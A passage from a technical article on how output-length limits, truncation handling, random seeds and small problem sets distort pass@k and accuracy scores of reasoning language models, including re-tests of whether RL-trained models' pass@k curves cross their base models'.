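| AIME 2024, earlier method (DAPO) | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| AIME 2024, FIPO | 56% | 73% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, earlier method (DAPO) | 38% | 47% | 63% |
| AIME 2025, FIPO | 43% | 50% | 67% |

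The developers treat average accuracy as the best sign of reliability and say that FIPO did less to widen the range of problems the model can solve. Each of the two gains in pass@32 is one more problem solved out of 30, which could easily be luck.

Other comparisons find that training mainly improves consistency. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 public RL-trained models with their base models on physics problems. In 16 pairs the base model nearly always finished its answers within the output limit, and in all 16 the trained model was right more often when it finished. Problems that the base model failed in all eight tries added only 0.3 points to accuracy on average over the 20 pairs, after subtracting the reverse cases. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) reports the same pattern for an AI agent, whose pass@5 and pass@20 barely moved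 after further training while its chance of succeeding every time rose. Measuring only pass@k for large k would have missed most of the improvement in both cases.

Hariri's group has since moved towards reporting both how often a set of samples contains a correct answer and how consistently the model produces correct ones. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure both, and separately score the complete system, including whatever picks the final answer. They also warn that an imperfect checker lets more wrong answers through as the number of samples grows.

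Rare successes are less useful when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model's success rate is 20%, the first answer the checker accepts is correct 96% of the time. If the success rate is 1%, the first accepted answer is correct only about half the time. Further tries don't improve those odds, because accepted answers are still wrong about as often as they are right.

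## How a maximum output length changes a benchmark score

The scores in the earlier sections also depend on how much the evaluator let the model write. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K several times and changed only the output limit:

| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
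| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 8 tokens, the model got one problem right, which clearly understates its ability to do grade-school arithmetic. When a limit of 8,000 or 32,000 tokens cuts off some of a reasoning model's answers to AIME problems, the score also understates its ability, but less obviously.

### Failure or missing measurement

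Counting truncated answers as failures measures how often the model delivers a correct answer within the limit. This is sensible because users pay for every token, wait for the answer and face their provider's own limit. The rule also gives every sample a definite score, and a model that is making no progress can't improve its score by generating more text. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* uses this rule for AIME and HMMT. On code and some easier tests, it applies the ordinary checker to truncated answers, so one that already contains the right result can still score.

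There is a case for treating a truncated answer as a missing measurement, because the evaluator chose the limit. When a sample is cut off at 8,000 tokens, the evaluator knows that the model needed more than 8,000, but not whether its answer would have been correct. Statisticians call this a censored observation, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmark scores, takes this view. Truncation had pushed the GSM8K scores of two Qwen models well below the published figures, so *CleanScore* reran both with a 768-token limit, which eliminated truncation. It logged the plan beforehand and reported the new results beside the old ones. For three other models, first run at 320 tokens, a longer limit reduced truncation to 2% or less.

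Counting truncated answers as wrong measures accuracy within a limit of L tokens. Accuracy without a limit is a different quantity, and a truncated sample doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly with more tokens. Deleting truncated samples for this reason is a mistake, because the accuracy of the remaining samples measures neither quantity.

### What dropping truncated answers does

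If a model scores s with truncated answers counted as wrong, and a fraction t of its answers are truncated, dropping those answers gives a score of s/(1 − t). This usually overestimates the model's accuracy without a limit, because the truncated answers would have been right less often than the finished ones. Models write more on hard problems and when they are going wrong. Althoubi found that length alone separated right answers from wrong ones well on MATH-500. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.84 and 0.93 for all eight models.

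Dropping truncated answers favours a model that often hits the output limit on hard problems. In an invented example, a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and Models C and D always solve the easy ones. On the hard ones, Model C hits the limit 90% of the time and gets half of its finished answers right, while Model D always finishes and is right 40% of the time.

| | Truncated answers count as wrong | Truncated answers dropped |
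|---|---|---|
| Model C | 52.5% | 95.5% |
| Model D | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Model C solves a hard problem 5% of the time and model D 40%, but dropping truncated attempts puts C far ahead because it removes nearly all of C's attempts at hard problems. If the evaluator averages within each problem first, C still scores higher, 75% to 70%.

A length limit changes real scores in the same way. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) drew 100 answers from Qwen3-8B to each AIME 2024 problem. They wanted to know when to stop a model that is not making progress, so they discarded every answer above a certain length, measured in words rather than tokens, and scored the rest.

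| Word limit | Accuracy on the answers kept | Share of answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% |
| 16,000 | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| 10,000 | 82.9% | 38.6% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% | 49.9% |

Discarding answers longer than 12,000 words raises the model's score from 73.2% to 80.6%. Counting those answers as wrong would instead lower it to about 56.5% (80.6% of the remaining 70.1%). These figures imply that about 56% of the discarded answers were correct, so a 12,000-word limit would have cut off many correct solutions.

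The 8,000-word percentage does not seem to be a plain share of the answers kept. If it and the 10,000-word percentage both were, lowering the limit from 10,000 to 8,000 words would remove 11.3% of all answers, but the correct answers removed would make up 14.9% of all answers, which is impossible. One explanation is that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi averaged over problems and gave zero to any problem with no answers left. Dropping answers that exceed a strict limit can leave the hardest problems with nothing to score, so the evaluator must either count those problems as zero or leave them out. If the 12,000-word figure is also such an average, the estimates of 56.5% and 56% are only approximate.

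Rashid and Kellis (2026) give a more extreme case in *Retrieved but not ranked*. To test whether seeing a related problem helps a model with competition mathematics, they gave DeepSeek-v4-flash 210 problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Without a related problem, it finished 146 and got 144 of those right, or 98.6%. The other 64 answers hit the limit. Its reported accuracy was 69.5%, which they conclude mostly reflects whether a solution fits within the limit. Their conclusion is fair, but 98.6% is no better as an estimate of the model's ability, because the 64 unfinished problems are probably its hardest.

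In an earlier pilot, Rashid and Kellis found that truncation also depended on the prompt. The model hit the output limit on 50% to 53% of problems when the prompt included extra material and on 38.6% when it didn't. With the most helpful material, accuracy was 63.6% over all answers and 82.9% over the finished answers. They discarded the pilot because neither accuracy figure allowed a fair comparison between prompts.

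### Success rate under a limit

Under an output limit of L tokens, a problem's success rate is the probability that a sample is correct and also finishes within L. Call it p(L). It can't be higher than the success rate without a limit, p, and it takes the place of p in the formula for pass@k:

1 − (1 − p(L))^k

Suppose the limit cuts off half of the correct solutions to a problem, so that p(L) = p/2. The effect depends on how hard the problem is:

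| Success rate without a limit | pass@1 | pass@1 under the limit | pass@128 | pass@128 under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

On the easy problem, the limit halves accuracy but leaves pass@128 unchanged, because 128 tries are enough with or without the limit. On the problem with p = 0.02, accuracy falls only to 0.01, but pass@128 falls from 0.92 to 0.72. The evaluator would need about 257 tries under the limit to return to 0.92.

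If every correct solution a model would write for a problem is longer than the output limit L, its chance of solving the problem within that limit, p(L), is zero, and more tries don't help. On a 30-problem AIME set, each such problem lowers the highest possible pass@k by 3.3 percentage points. In the results, it looks the same as a problem the model can't solve at any length, so an evaluator who treats every problem failed in all k tries as beyond the model's ability would wrongly include it.

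### The range a truncated score allows

The measured score s and the truncation rate t put bounds on what the score would have been without a limit. It would have been s if none of the truncated answers had ended up correct, and s + t if all of them had. Althoubi reports both numbers for each model and benchmark. The table covers four of the models on AIME, with reasoning on and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

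| Model | Accuracy (s) | Truncation rate (t) | Possible accuracy without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 9.2% | 72.2% to 81.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.3% | 7.9% | 76.3% to 84.2% |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 70.8% | 11.4% | 70.8% to 82.2% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 77.5% | 10.3% | 77.5% to 87.8% |

All four ranges overlap, so these figures alone aren't enough to determine how the models would rank without a limit. On MATH-500, the range for Qwen3-8B is only 95.7% to 96.3%. Dropping the truncated answers always gives a score inside the range, but for Qwen3-8B on AIME that score is 79.5%, close to the top of the range.

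Verma's sweep provides a check. At 512 tokens, the range is 92.0% to 95.0%, and the score at 1,024 tokens, 93.2%, falls inside it.

The bounds assume that the limit doesn't affect what the model writes before reaching it. This fails if the evaluator tells the model how many tokens it has, or makes it answer immediately when it runs out. The bounds also assume that truncated answers were marked wrong, but often some were marked correct. In Verma's run at 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the answers finished, but 51.55% were marked correct. At least 10.7% of all the answers must therefore have hit the limit and been marked correct, presumably because the checker found the right number in the text. Rashid and Kellis gave credit to two truncated answers for the same reason. The upper bound still holds, but the lower one is less reliable, because a model that has written down the right number may still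 give a different final answer.

Truncation can make pass@k far more uncertain than accuracy. Suppose a model gets no correct answers in 128 attempts at a problem, and three of the attempts were truncated. Its accuracy on the problem is between 0 and 2.3%, but whether the problem counts as solved depends on whether any of the three would have been correct. If this happens on five of 30 problems, the benchmark's pass@128 is uncertain by 17 points, even though only about 2% of the answers to those problems were truncated.

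### Hard problems lose the most

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 75% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers on AIME ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

The limit of 8,192 tokens applied during reinforcement learning, so these are not truncation rates from a test. The team treated any longer answer as incorrect to teach the model to be brief. The 75% must describe the model before this training, since its AIME answers afterwards averaged only 4,465 tokens. Testing the original model with that limit would have cut off three quarters of its AIME answers.

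A limit in training changes the model itself, and here too the hard problems suffered most:

| Limit during training | AIME accuracy | Average AIME answer (tokens) | MATH500 accuracy | Average MATH500 answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 15,956 | 83.9% | 5,042 |
| 8,192 | 24.8% | 4,465 | 81.8% | 1,795 |
| 4,096 | 19.2% | 2,481 | 77.7% | 1,054 |

After training with the tightest output limit, the model lost a third of its AIME accuracy and about 7% of its MATH500 accuracy. A low score after such training reflects what the model learned to do, so raising the limit at test time would probably not restore the accuracy.

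Althoubi's figures come from tests that used the same output limit for every benchmark. Across the eight models, truncation rates ranged from 0.08% to 0.88% on MATH-500 and from 0.28% to 11.4% on AIME. Pooling the benchmarks hides this difference. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on hit the limit in about 1.2% of its answers over all five benchmarks but in 9.2% of its answers on AIME, which accounted for 66 of the roughly 111 truncated answers.

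### Slow reasoning and endless repetition

A truncated answer can come from a model that is making progress and needs more tokens, or from one that is stuck and would never stop. A higher limit helps in the first case and only costs more money in the second, so the most direct way to tell them apart is to raise the limit and see whether the truncation rate falls.

Yang measured a truncation rate of 30.6% at about 8,000 tokens with the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The rate fell to 15.5% at 16,000 tokens and 5.6% at 32,000, so most of the answers cut off at 8,000 tokens would have finished within 32,000. On 1,060 newer competition problems, 7.8% of answers still hit the limit at 32,000.

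Raising the limit beyond that may do little. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of this model with reinforcement learning, using different length penalties. The versions with the longest answers were less accurate than those with mid-length answers. To test whether truncation was the cause, the team doubled the combined limit for prompt and answer from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Truncation rates hardly changed, and the accuracy gap remained. Most answers that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000, which suggests that many of them would never have ended. The comparison with Yang's figures isn't exact, since the test problems differ and Nohara's versions had a 16,000-token limit in training, which may have left few sound solutions of 32,000 tokens or more.

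Rashid and Kellis raised the output limit for DeepSeek-v4-flash in stages, and the truncation rate fell from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. They stopped trying to eliminate truncation, and suggest that it depends at least as much on how hard the problems are as on the limit.

An evaluator who has tested only one limit can still use answer lengths to help distinguish loops from slow reasoning. In Althoubi's AIME tests with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B averaged about 5,000 tokens per answer and hit the 32,768-token limit 6.8% of the time. The truncated answers contributed about 2,200 tokens to that average, so the others averaged about 3,000. The truncated answers were therefore about eleven times as long as the rest, and answers that long with reasoning off look like loops. With reasoning on, the overall average was about 16,000 tokens, and finished answers averaged about 14,400. The truncated answers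 were only a little over twice as long as the finished ones, which is consistent with slow reasoning, although some could be loops.

Reading the end of a truncated answer is more reliable. A model stuck in a loop often repeats the same sentence or paragraph, and a program can detect this by compressing the last few thousand tokens, because repeated text shrinks to a small fraction of its size. The program will miss a model that keeps returning to an approach it has abandoned but words it differently each time.

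Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had Qwen3-8B label each line of its own AIME reasoning by whether it backtracked, meaning that it retracted or redid earlier work. Nearly all correct answers included some backtracking, usually early on, but in wrong answers it continued. On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained an average of about 4.7 clusters of backtracking, compared with 1.8 in correct answers. In the last twentieth of the text, 21% to 25% of the lines in wrong answers were backtracks, compared with 4% to 5% in correct ones. Repeated backtracking late in a truncated answer is therefore a sign that more tokens wouldn't have helped, though only a statistical one.

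### Continuing an answer and drawing a new one

An evaluator who decides that the limit was too low can continue each truncated answer from where it stopped. A language model generates each token from the text so far, so continuing with the same settings gives the same result on average as a higher limit from the start. Rerunning the whole test at the higher limit, as CleanScore did, is also sound.

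Keeping the finished answers and drawing new ones only in place of the truncated ones is cheaper than a full rerun, but it biases the score. For one problem, let a be the probability that a sample is correct within the old limit, b the probability that it is correct but finishes between the old limit and the new one, and t the truncation rate at the old limit. The expected scores are

- continuing the truncated answers, or rerunning everything: a + b
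- redrawing only the truncated answers: a + t(a + b)

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and gets stuck in a loop the other half. Its success rate is 0.5 at any output limit. Redrawing each truncated answer once raises the measured rate to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because looping answers get another attempt and completed wrong answers don't. Redrawing also gives the model more than k tries in a pass@k score.

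Redrawing overstates the score when the truncated answers, if finished, would have been right less often than a typical sample, as one would expect if they ran long because the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It can understate the score when long answers are right more often. If a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and t = 0.6, the true rate is 0.70, but redrawing gives 0.62.

Regenerating only the truncated answers at a higher token limit can inflate a benchmark score. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* did this for two models that had first answered the 60 HMMT 2025 problems with a 16,000-token limit. It regenerated their truncated answers at 32,000 tokens and reused the rest, while the other models had full runs at the higher limit. One of the two was the baseline for the new method, the small model working alone. It scored 46.4%, against 64.6% for the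 same model with the best version of the method. If regeneration inflated the baseline, the method's real advantage was larger than reported. A separate run of the baseline at 32,000 tokens scored 44.3%, which is consistent with inflation. But on AIME the separate run scored about two points higher than the original, so the gap may be noise.

### Hidden reasoning and inherited limits

Many companies don't show users the model's full chain of thought. The hidden tokens can still use up the output limit, so the evaluator may get back an empty or unfinished answer with no explanation. The evaluator can't continue the answer without the hidden text, so the only fair fix is a full rerun.

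Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens in total. The model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and never reached its answer, so the 8.4% it scored came from unfinished responses.

Rashid and Kellis used other language models to select related problems. One model's hidden reasoning used up its output limit twice before they found the setting responsible. A second model hit its limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, but their program still extracted a valid choice from the unfinished text. Checking whether the program found an answer would therefore have missed the problem, which showed up in the stop reason, a field in each response that records whether the model ended by itself or ran out of tokens.

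*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models who had invented things like the radio. Two reasoning models often used up their output limit on hidden reasoning before answering, even though the questions need no calculation. The team turned off the reasoning and generated the answers again, after which almost all were complete. This is a reasonable fix for a study of what models say about history, but in a mathematics test it would change what the score measures. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME falls from 72.2% to 19.4%.

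A tight limit also lowers some models' scores more than others'. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, measured how many tokens four leading models of the time normally used, then limited them to a fraction of that number. With 30% of its usual tokens on AIME problems, Grok 4.1 still scored 80% to 90%, depending on the form of reasoning they asked for. GPT-5.1 scored 10% to 27%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7% to 47%. Truncation can therefore reverse which of two pass@k curves is higher.

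Su and colleagues also found that DeepSeek, with half its usual tokens, scored 17% when it reasoned and 53% when it answered directly. They suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model. A simpler explanation is that a response cut off mid-reasoning contains no answer and scores zero, while a direct answer is short enough to fit. Grok scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens, either because it normally writes far more than it needs or because the limit didn't cover all of its hidden reasoning.

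Some evaluators never choose a limit, so the software they use to run or test the model applies its default maximum number of new tokens. These defaults date from tasks with short outputs, such as picking a letter or a label, and Verma warns against reusing them without checking how many answers reach them. A hosting company may also impose a lower limit that evaluators don't notice, and MathArena's reviewers watch for this.

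## Whether curve crossings survive longer output limits and more problems

The dispute over reinforcement learning (RL) centres on crossings, where the base model's pass@k curve overtakes the RL-trained model's. A tight output limit can lower either curve, and chance can shift both at large k, so either effect could create or hide a crossing. Yang tested how many of these crossings remain with longer limits, more problems and error bars suited to the question.

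### Error bars for a whole curve

Yang subtracts the base model's pass@k from the RL-trained model's pass@k on the same problems and plots the difference against k. The difference is positive where the RL-trained model leads, and the two pass@k curves cross where it falls below zero.

Using the same problems for both models removes much of the noise from the comparison. If each model's success rates vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.4, testing each model on its own 30 problems would give a standard error of about 10 points for the difference in accuracy. But mostly the same problems are hard for both models. If the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of only 0.15 across problems, a shared set of 30 gives a standard error of about 2.7 points.

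Published pass@k plots have either no error bars or a separate bar at each k. Separate bars can't establish a crossing, because a 95% bar is right 95% of the time only at a single k, and searching 128 values for one where the bar on the difference between two models falls below zero gives many more chances to be wrong. A crossing also requires both a lead at some small k and a deficit at a larger one, and separate bars don't test the two jointly.

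Every point on the curve of pass@k differences between the RL-trained and base models comes from the same samples, so a long stretch below zero is not repeated confirmation. Suppose the base model solves one problem once in 128 samples and the RL-trained model never does. That one sample lowers the difference on that problem by k/128 at every k. On a 30-problem benchmark, it lowers the average difference by 0.8 percentage points at k = 32, 1.7 at k = 64 and 3.3 at k = 128.

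Yang therefore uses a simultaneous band, a pair of lines far enough apart that the entire true curve lies between them 95% of the time. To find the width, a program draws one random number for each problem, multiplies that problem's deviation from the average curve at every k by that number, and averages the results over all problems. This gives an artificial error curve in which errors at neighbouring values of k move together as they do in the real data. The program repeats this 4,000 times, records the largest error at any k each time, and sets the width so that 95% of the artificial curves stay inside the band.

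In Yang's main test, the band extended 2.55 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for separate error bars. The usual correction for 128 unrelated tests would widen this to about 3.55, which is more than necessary because results at neighbouring k are almost the same. In simulations of one comparison, Yang's method detected a real loss 22% of the time, while the usual correction detected it 11% of the time.

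A crossing counts as supported only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k. Yang also runs a weaker test of whether the RL-trained model falls behind at any k. The test's p-value is an upper bound on the chance of seeing a dip at least as deep as the one observed if that model were never really behind.

### The same models at three output limits

DeepScaleR-1.5B is an RL-trained version of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Yang tested it and its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three output limits. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means DeepScaleR leads.

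| Output limit (tokens) | Truncation rate, base | Truncation rate, DeepScaleR | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at the largest k | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible from k = 27, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported |

At 32,000 tokens, the band for the first loss ran from k = 9 to k = 33. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR was ahead at every k, and by 19 points at k = 1. About 60% of that 19-point lead disappeared at the highest limit, so most of it came from the base model running out of tokens.

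Here the tight limit hid a crossing because it cut off more of the base model's answers. On code, a tight limit cut off more of the RL-trained models' answers instead. Yang tested DeepScaleR and ProRL, a model that Nvidia trained with RL for unusually long, on 542 short programming problems. With 8,000 tokens, both had higher pass@1 than their shared base model, and neither showed a supported crossing. With 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 50% of the base model's answers and between 61% and 82% of the RL-trained models' answers, and both RL-trained models fell significantly below the base at every k up to 64.

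The result at 16,000 tokens shows that a visible crossing can be unreliable. The weaker test gave a p-value of 0.029, which would be significant for a single test. But it was one of five tests, and the smallest of five p-values has to be below 0.01 to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. When Yang repeated the comparison on 500 new problems, DeepScaleR stayed ahead through k = 64.

The 1,000 problems were also a poor sample for this purpose. Half came from MATH500 and half from DeepScaleR's training data, where its lead at small k was larger. Neither half alone provided enough evidence for the crossing at 32,000 tokens.

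Raising the output limit doesn't help when a base model rarely stops writing. Qwen2.5-1.5B hit the limit in 78.4% of its answers at 8,000 tokens and 76.9% at 32,000, and its accuracy stayed at 4.3%. The version trained by the SimpleRL-Zoo project led it by 26 points at k = 1 and 38 points at k = 128. Some of that lead probably comes from learning to finish an answer.

### Re-testing four models from the original dispute

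Yue and colleagues based much of their case on four SimpleRL-Zoo models. Yang re-tested all four on his 1,000 problems, with 128 samples per problem and an 8,000-token limit. The limit cut off less than 2% of answers from either model in each of the three Qwen pairs, so truncation was not a concern for those pairs.

| Base model | Curves cross at k = | p-value for falling behind | Range for the first loss |
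|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 0.017 | 13 to 114 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34 | 0.15 | 14 or later, or never |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34 | 0.050 | 16 or later, or never |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 0.41 | 30 or later, or never |

All four curves crossed, but only the 7-billion-parameter pair met the criterion. The top of its band was below zero from k = 114 onward, but by less than a tenth of a point. Its p-value is also above 0.0125, the stricter threshold that applies to the smallest p-value among four tests. This was the only crossing to meet the criterion across all nine public RL-trained models that Yang tested at limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens.

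This weakens the evidence from these plots but does not show that the crossings are false. All four differences moved in the same direction, but they are not four independent confirmations because the comparisons used the same problems and similar training. ProRL's visible crossing failed the test at 16,000 tokens (p = 0.20) but passed at 32,000 tokens on a better set of problems.

Yang's 1,000 problems also differ from those in the original plots. He did not use Minerva, on which Yue's team had found the 32-billion-parameter base model about nine points ahead at k = 128. In the re-test, the three RL-trained Qwen models trailed by 1.7 to 2.5 points, which is much harder to tell from noise than a nine-point gap.

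### A test on 1,060 competition problems

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 problems and removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. Of these, 633 came from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems, 358 from English translations of China's 2023 university entrance exams, and the remaining 69 from AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. He fixed the analysis before drawing any samples, set a limit of 32,768 tokens and drew 128 samples per problem from four RL-trained models and their two base models.

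| RL-trained model | Truncation rate, RL-trained / base | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | First loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.7% / 7.8% | +7.6 | −2.0 | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.03% / 7.8% | +11.4 | −2.1 | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 0.2% / 2.8% | +5.3 | +0.8 | None found |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 7.6% / 2.8% | +3.7 | −0.1 | None supported |

The evidence supports crossings for the two small models but not for the two larger ones. ProRL argued that longer RL training widens the range of problems a model can solve, but its model's curve falls behind about as early as DeepScaleR's.

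The band for DeepScaleR shows how gradual the change is.

| k | Difference | 95% simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.6 | +6.6 to +8.6 |
| 4 | +3.1 | +2.1 to +4.0 |
| 8 | +1.5 | +0.5 to +2.4 |
| 16 | +0.4 | −0.6 to +1.4 |
| 48 | −0.9 | −2.1 to +0.2 |
| 64 | −1.3 | −2.6 to −0.1 |
| 128 | −2.0 | −3.6 to −0.4 |

The data are not enough to determine which model is ahead between k = 11 and k = 60. A 95% confidence interval computed for k = 48 alone would already exclude zero, but the simultaneous band still includes it. The loss at k = 128 is about 21 of the 1,060 problems.

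The remaining truncation falls almost entirely on the base model, so it works against the crossing. Yang calculated that the crossing would still be supported if up to 83% of the base model's failed truncated answers had ended correctly. Above that share, the base model would be so accurate at k = 1 that DeepScaleR would no longer have a clear early lead.

The size of the loss is much less certain than its existence. If 25% of the truncated answers had ended correctly, the loss at k = 128 would be 10.9 points instead of 2.0, and it would begin at k = 3 or 4. The 10.9 figure is probably too high, because it assumes the same chance of success on every problem. Some of the truncated answers are likely to be loops, and successes concentrated on fewer problems would raise pass@128 by less. On the 342 problems where neither model was ever cut off, the difference at k = 128 was −0.3 points and the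 band included zero. But those problems are mostly easy, and DeepScaleR's lead on them at k = 1 was less than two points.

Model size doesn't explain why two pairs crossed and two did not. The four RL-trained models differ in training data and methods as well as size, and the visible crossings in the SimpleRL-Zoo tests were on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Yang checked for overlap only with DeepScaleR's training data, so the other three may have trained on some of the test problems, which would help them at every k. AceReason-Nemotron could also fall behind beyond k = 128, because Yang's own trained models, which he sampled up to k = 4,096, fell behind only near k = 200.

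### The noise in a 30-problem benchmark

One year of AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a model's score on it is noisy. The score could change if the model attempted the same problems again or if the contest had different problems.

Take a model with an average success rate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 between problems. This is typical of a model that solves some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever. The average of p(1 − p), the sampling variance of one answer, is then 0.09. With m problems and n samples of each, the standard error of the model's accuracy is

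√((0.16 + 0.09/n) / m)

The 0.16 is the variance between problems (0.4 squared), and more samples do nothing to reduce it. In percentage points:

| Samples per problem | 30 problems | 300 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 7.3 | 2.3 |

One answer to each of 300 problems gives a better estimate than a million answers to each of 30. The standard error of 7.3 points applies when the evaluator wants to know how well the model does on problems of this kind. For its performance on these 30 problems alone, the variance between problems (0.16) no longer matters, and 64 samples per problem give a standard error of about 0.7 points.

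Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary between runs by testing nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks, with a different random seed for each run. They report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can't be a standard deviation on AIME, because 30 independent answers can't produce one above 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

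They recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks, which reduces this noise to about a third. They re-tested several small models that other groups had trained with RL from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using ten runs for each. The figures are average accuracy and the standard deviation between runs, in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
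| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but none of the three models is clearly better than the base model here. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 is 8.3 points with a standard error of about 2.6, so a re-run would be unlikely to erase it. It is also close to Yang's 7.6-point gain at 32,000 tokens.

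Hochlehnert's team also compared pass@5 and pass@10 to check whether training makes a model's answers less varied. DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024 was 9.0 points at k = 1, 0.6 at k = 5 and 0.2 at k = 10. On AMC 2023, its lead of 6.1 points at k = 1 became a deficit of 1.8 points at k = 5, which is less than one problem out of 40. They conclude that the loss of variety others had reported does not appear consistently. But they tested k only up to 10, which is too low to show most of the crossings in Yang's tests, and the shrinking lead matches his curve.

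For AIME 2025, the same comparison put DeepScaleR's lead at 4.4 points, while the averages in the table above differ by 8.0 points. These two measurements of its lead over the same baseline, from the same paper, differ by more than many published improvements.

### Settings that move the score

Other choices that have nothing to do with the model's training can also move its score. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested four versions of the DeepSeek model with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time and drawing 64 samples per problem. Together with Hochlehnert's team, they found these effects:

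| What changed | Largest shift in score | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computing cluster | 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Version of the AIME problem file | 3.9 points | Sun and colleagues |
| Instruction before or after the problem | Under 2 points | Sun and colleagues |
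| Number of graphics chips sharing the model | Under 2 points | Sun and colleagues |
| Nothing (same test run twice) | 1.4 points | Sun and colleagues |

Some AIME problems come with a diagram, which some versions of the file describe in drawing code and others leave out. Models usually scored higher with the full description. The 3.9-point shift is larger than the 2.6-point gap that Sun's team measured on AIME 2024 between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

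With 64 samples per problem, two runs of the same test on 30 problems should typically differ by about one point, so shifts under 2 points may be due to chance alone rather than the setting. Sun's team compared each shift with the difference between their two identical runs, but that difference looks too small. Four of the eight AIME scores matched to the decimal, which would rarely happen with independent samples, so the two runs probably shared some of their randomness.

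Chance could explain some of the difference between clusters. If five clusters each ran the same model ten times, their best and worst averages would differ by roughly four to six points by chance alone. Hochlehnert's team found an 8-point gap for one small model, which is larger, but not by much.

Reusing a random seed can ruin a pass@k test without a visible error. Sun's team drew 16 samples per problem with the same fixed seed every time. In 37 of 48 such tests of the smallest model, the score after one sample never changed over the next 15, so the extra samples were evidently near copies. Such samples would produce an almost flat pass@k curve, which an evaluator might mistake for a sign that the model has reached its limit.

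Drawing many samples per problem also tends to produce misleadingly small error bars. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained one model to combine the strengths of several specialists and drew 50 answers to each problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025. They point out that repeated answers do not add independent problems. Yet their standard errors for accuracy, between 0.1 and 0.7 points, come from repeating the evaluation five times on the same problems. If a model's success rates vary as in the example above, a different set of 90 problems could easily change its accuracy by four points.

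### More problems or more samples

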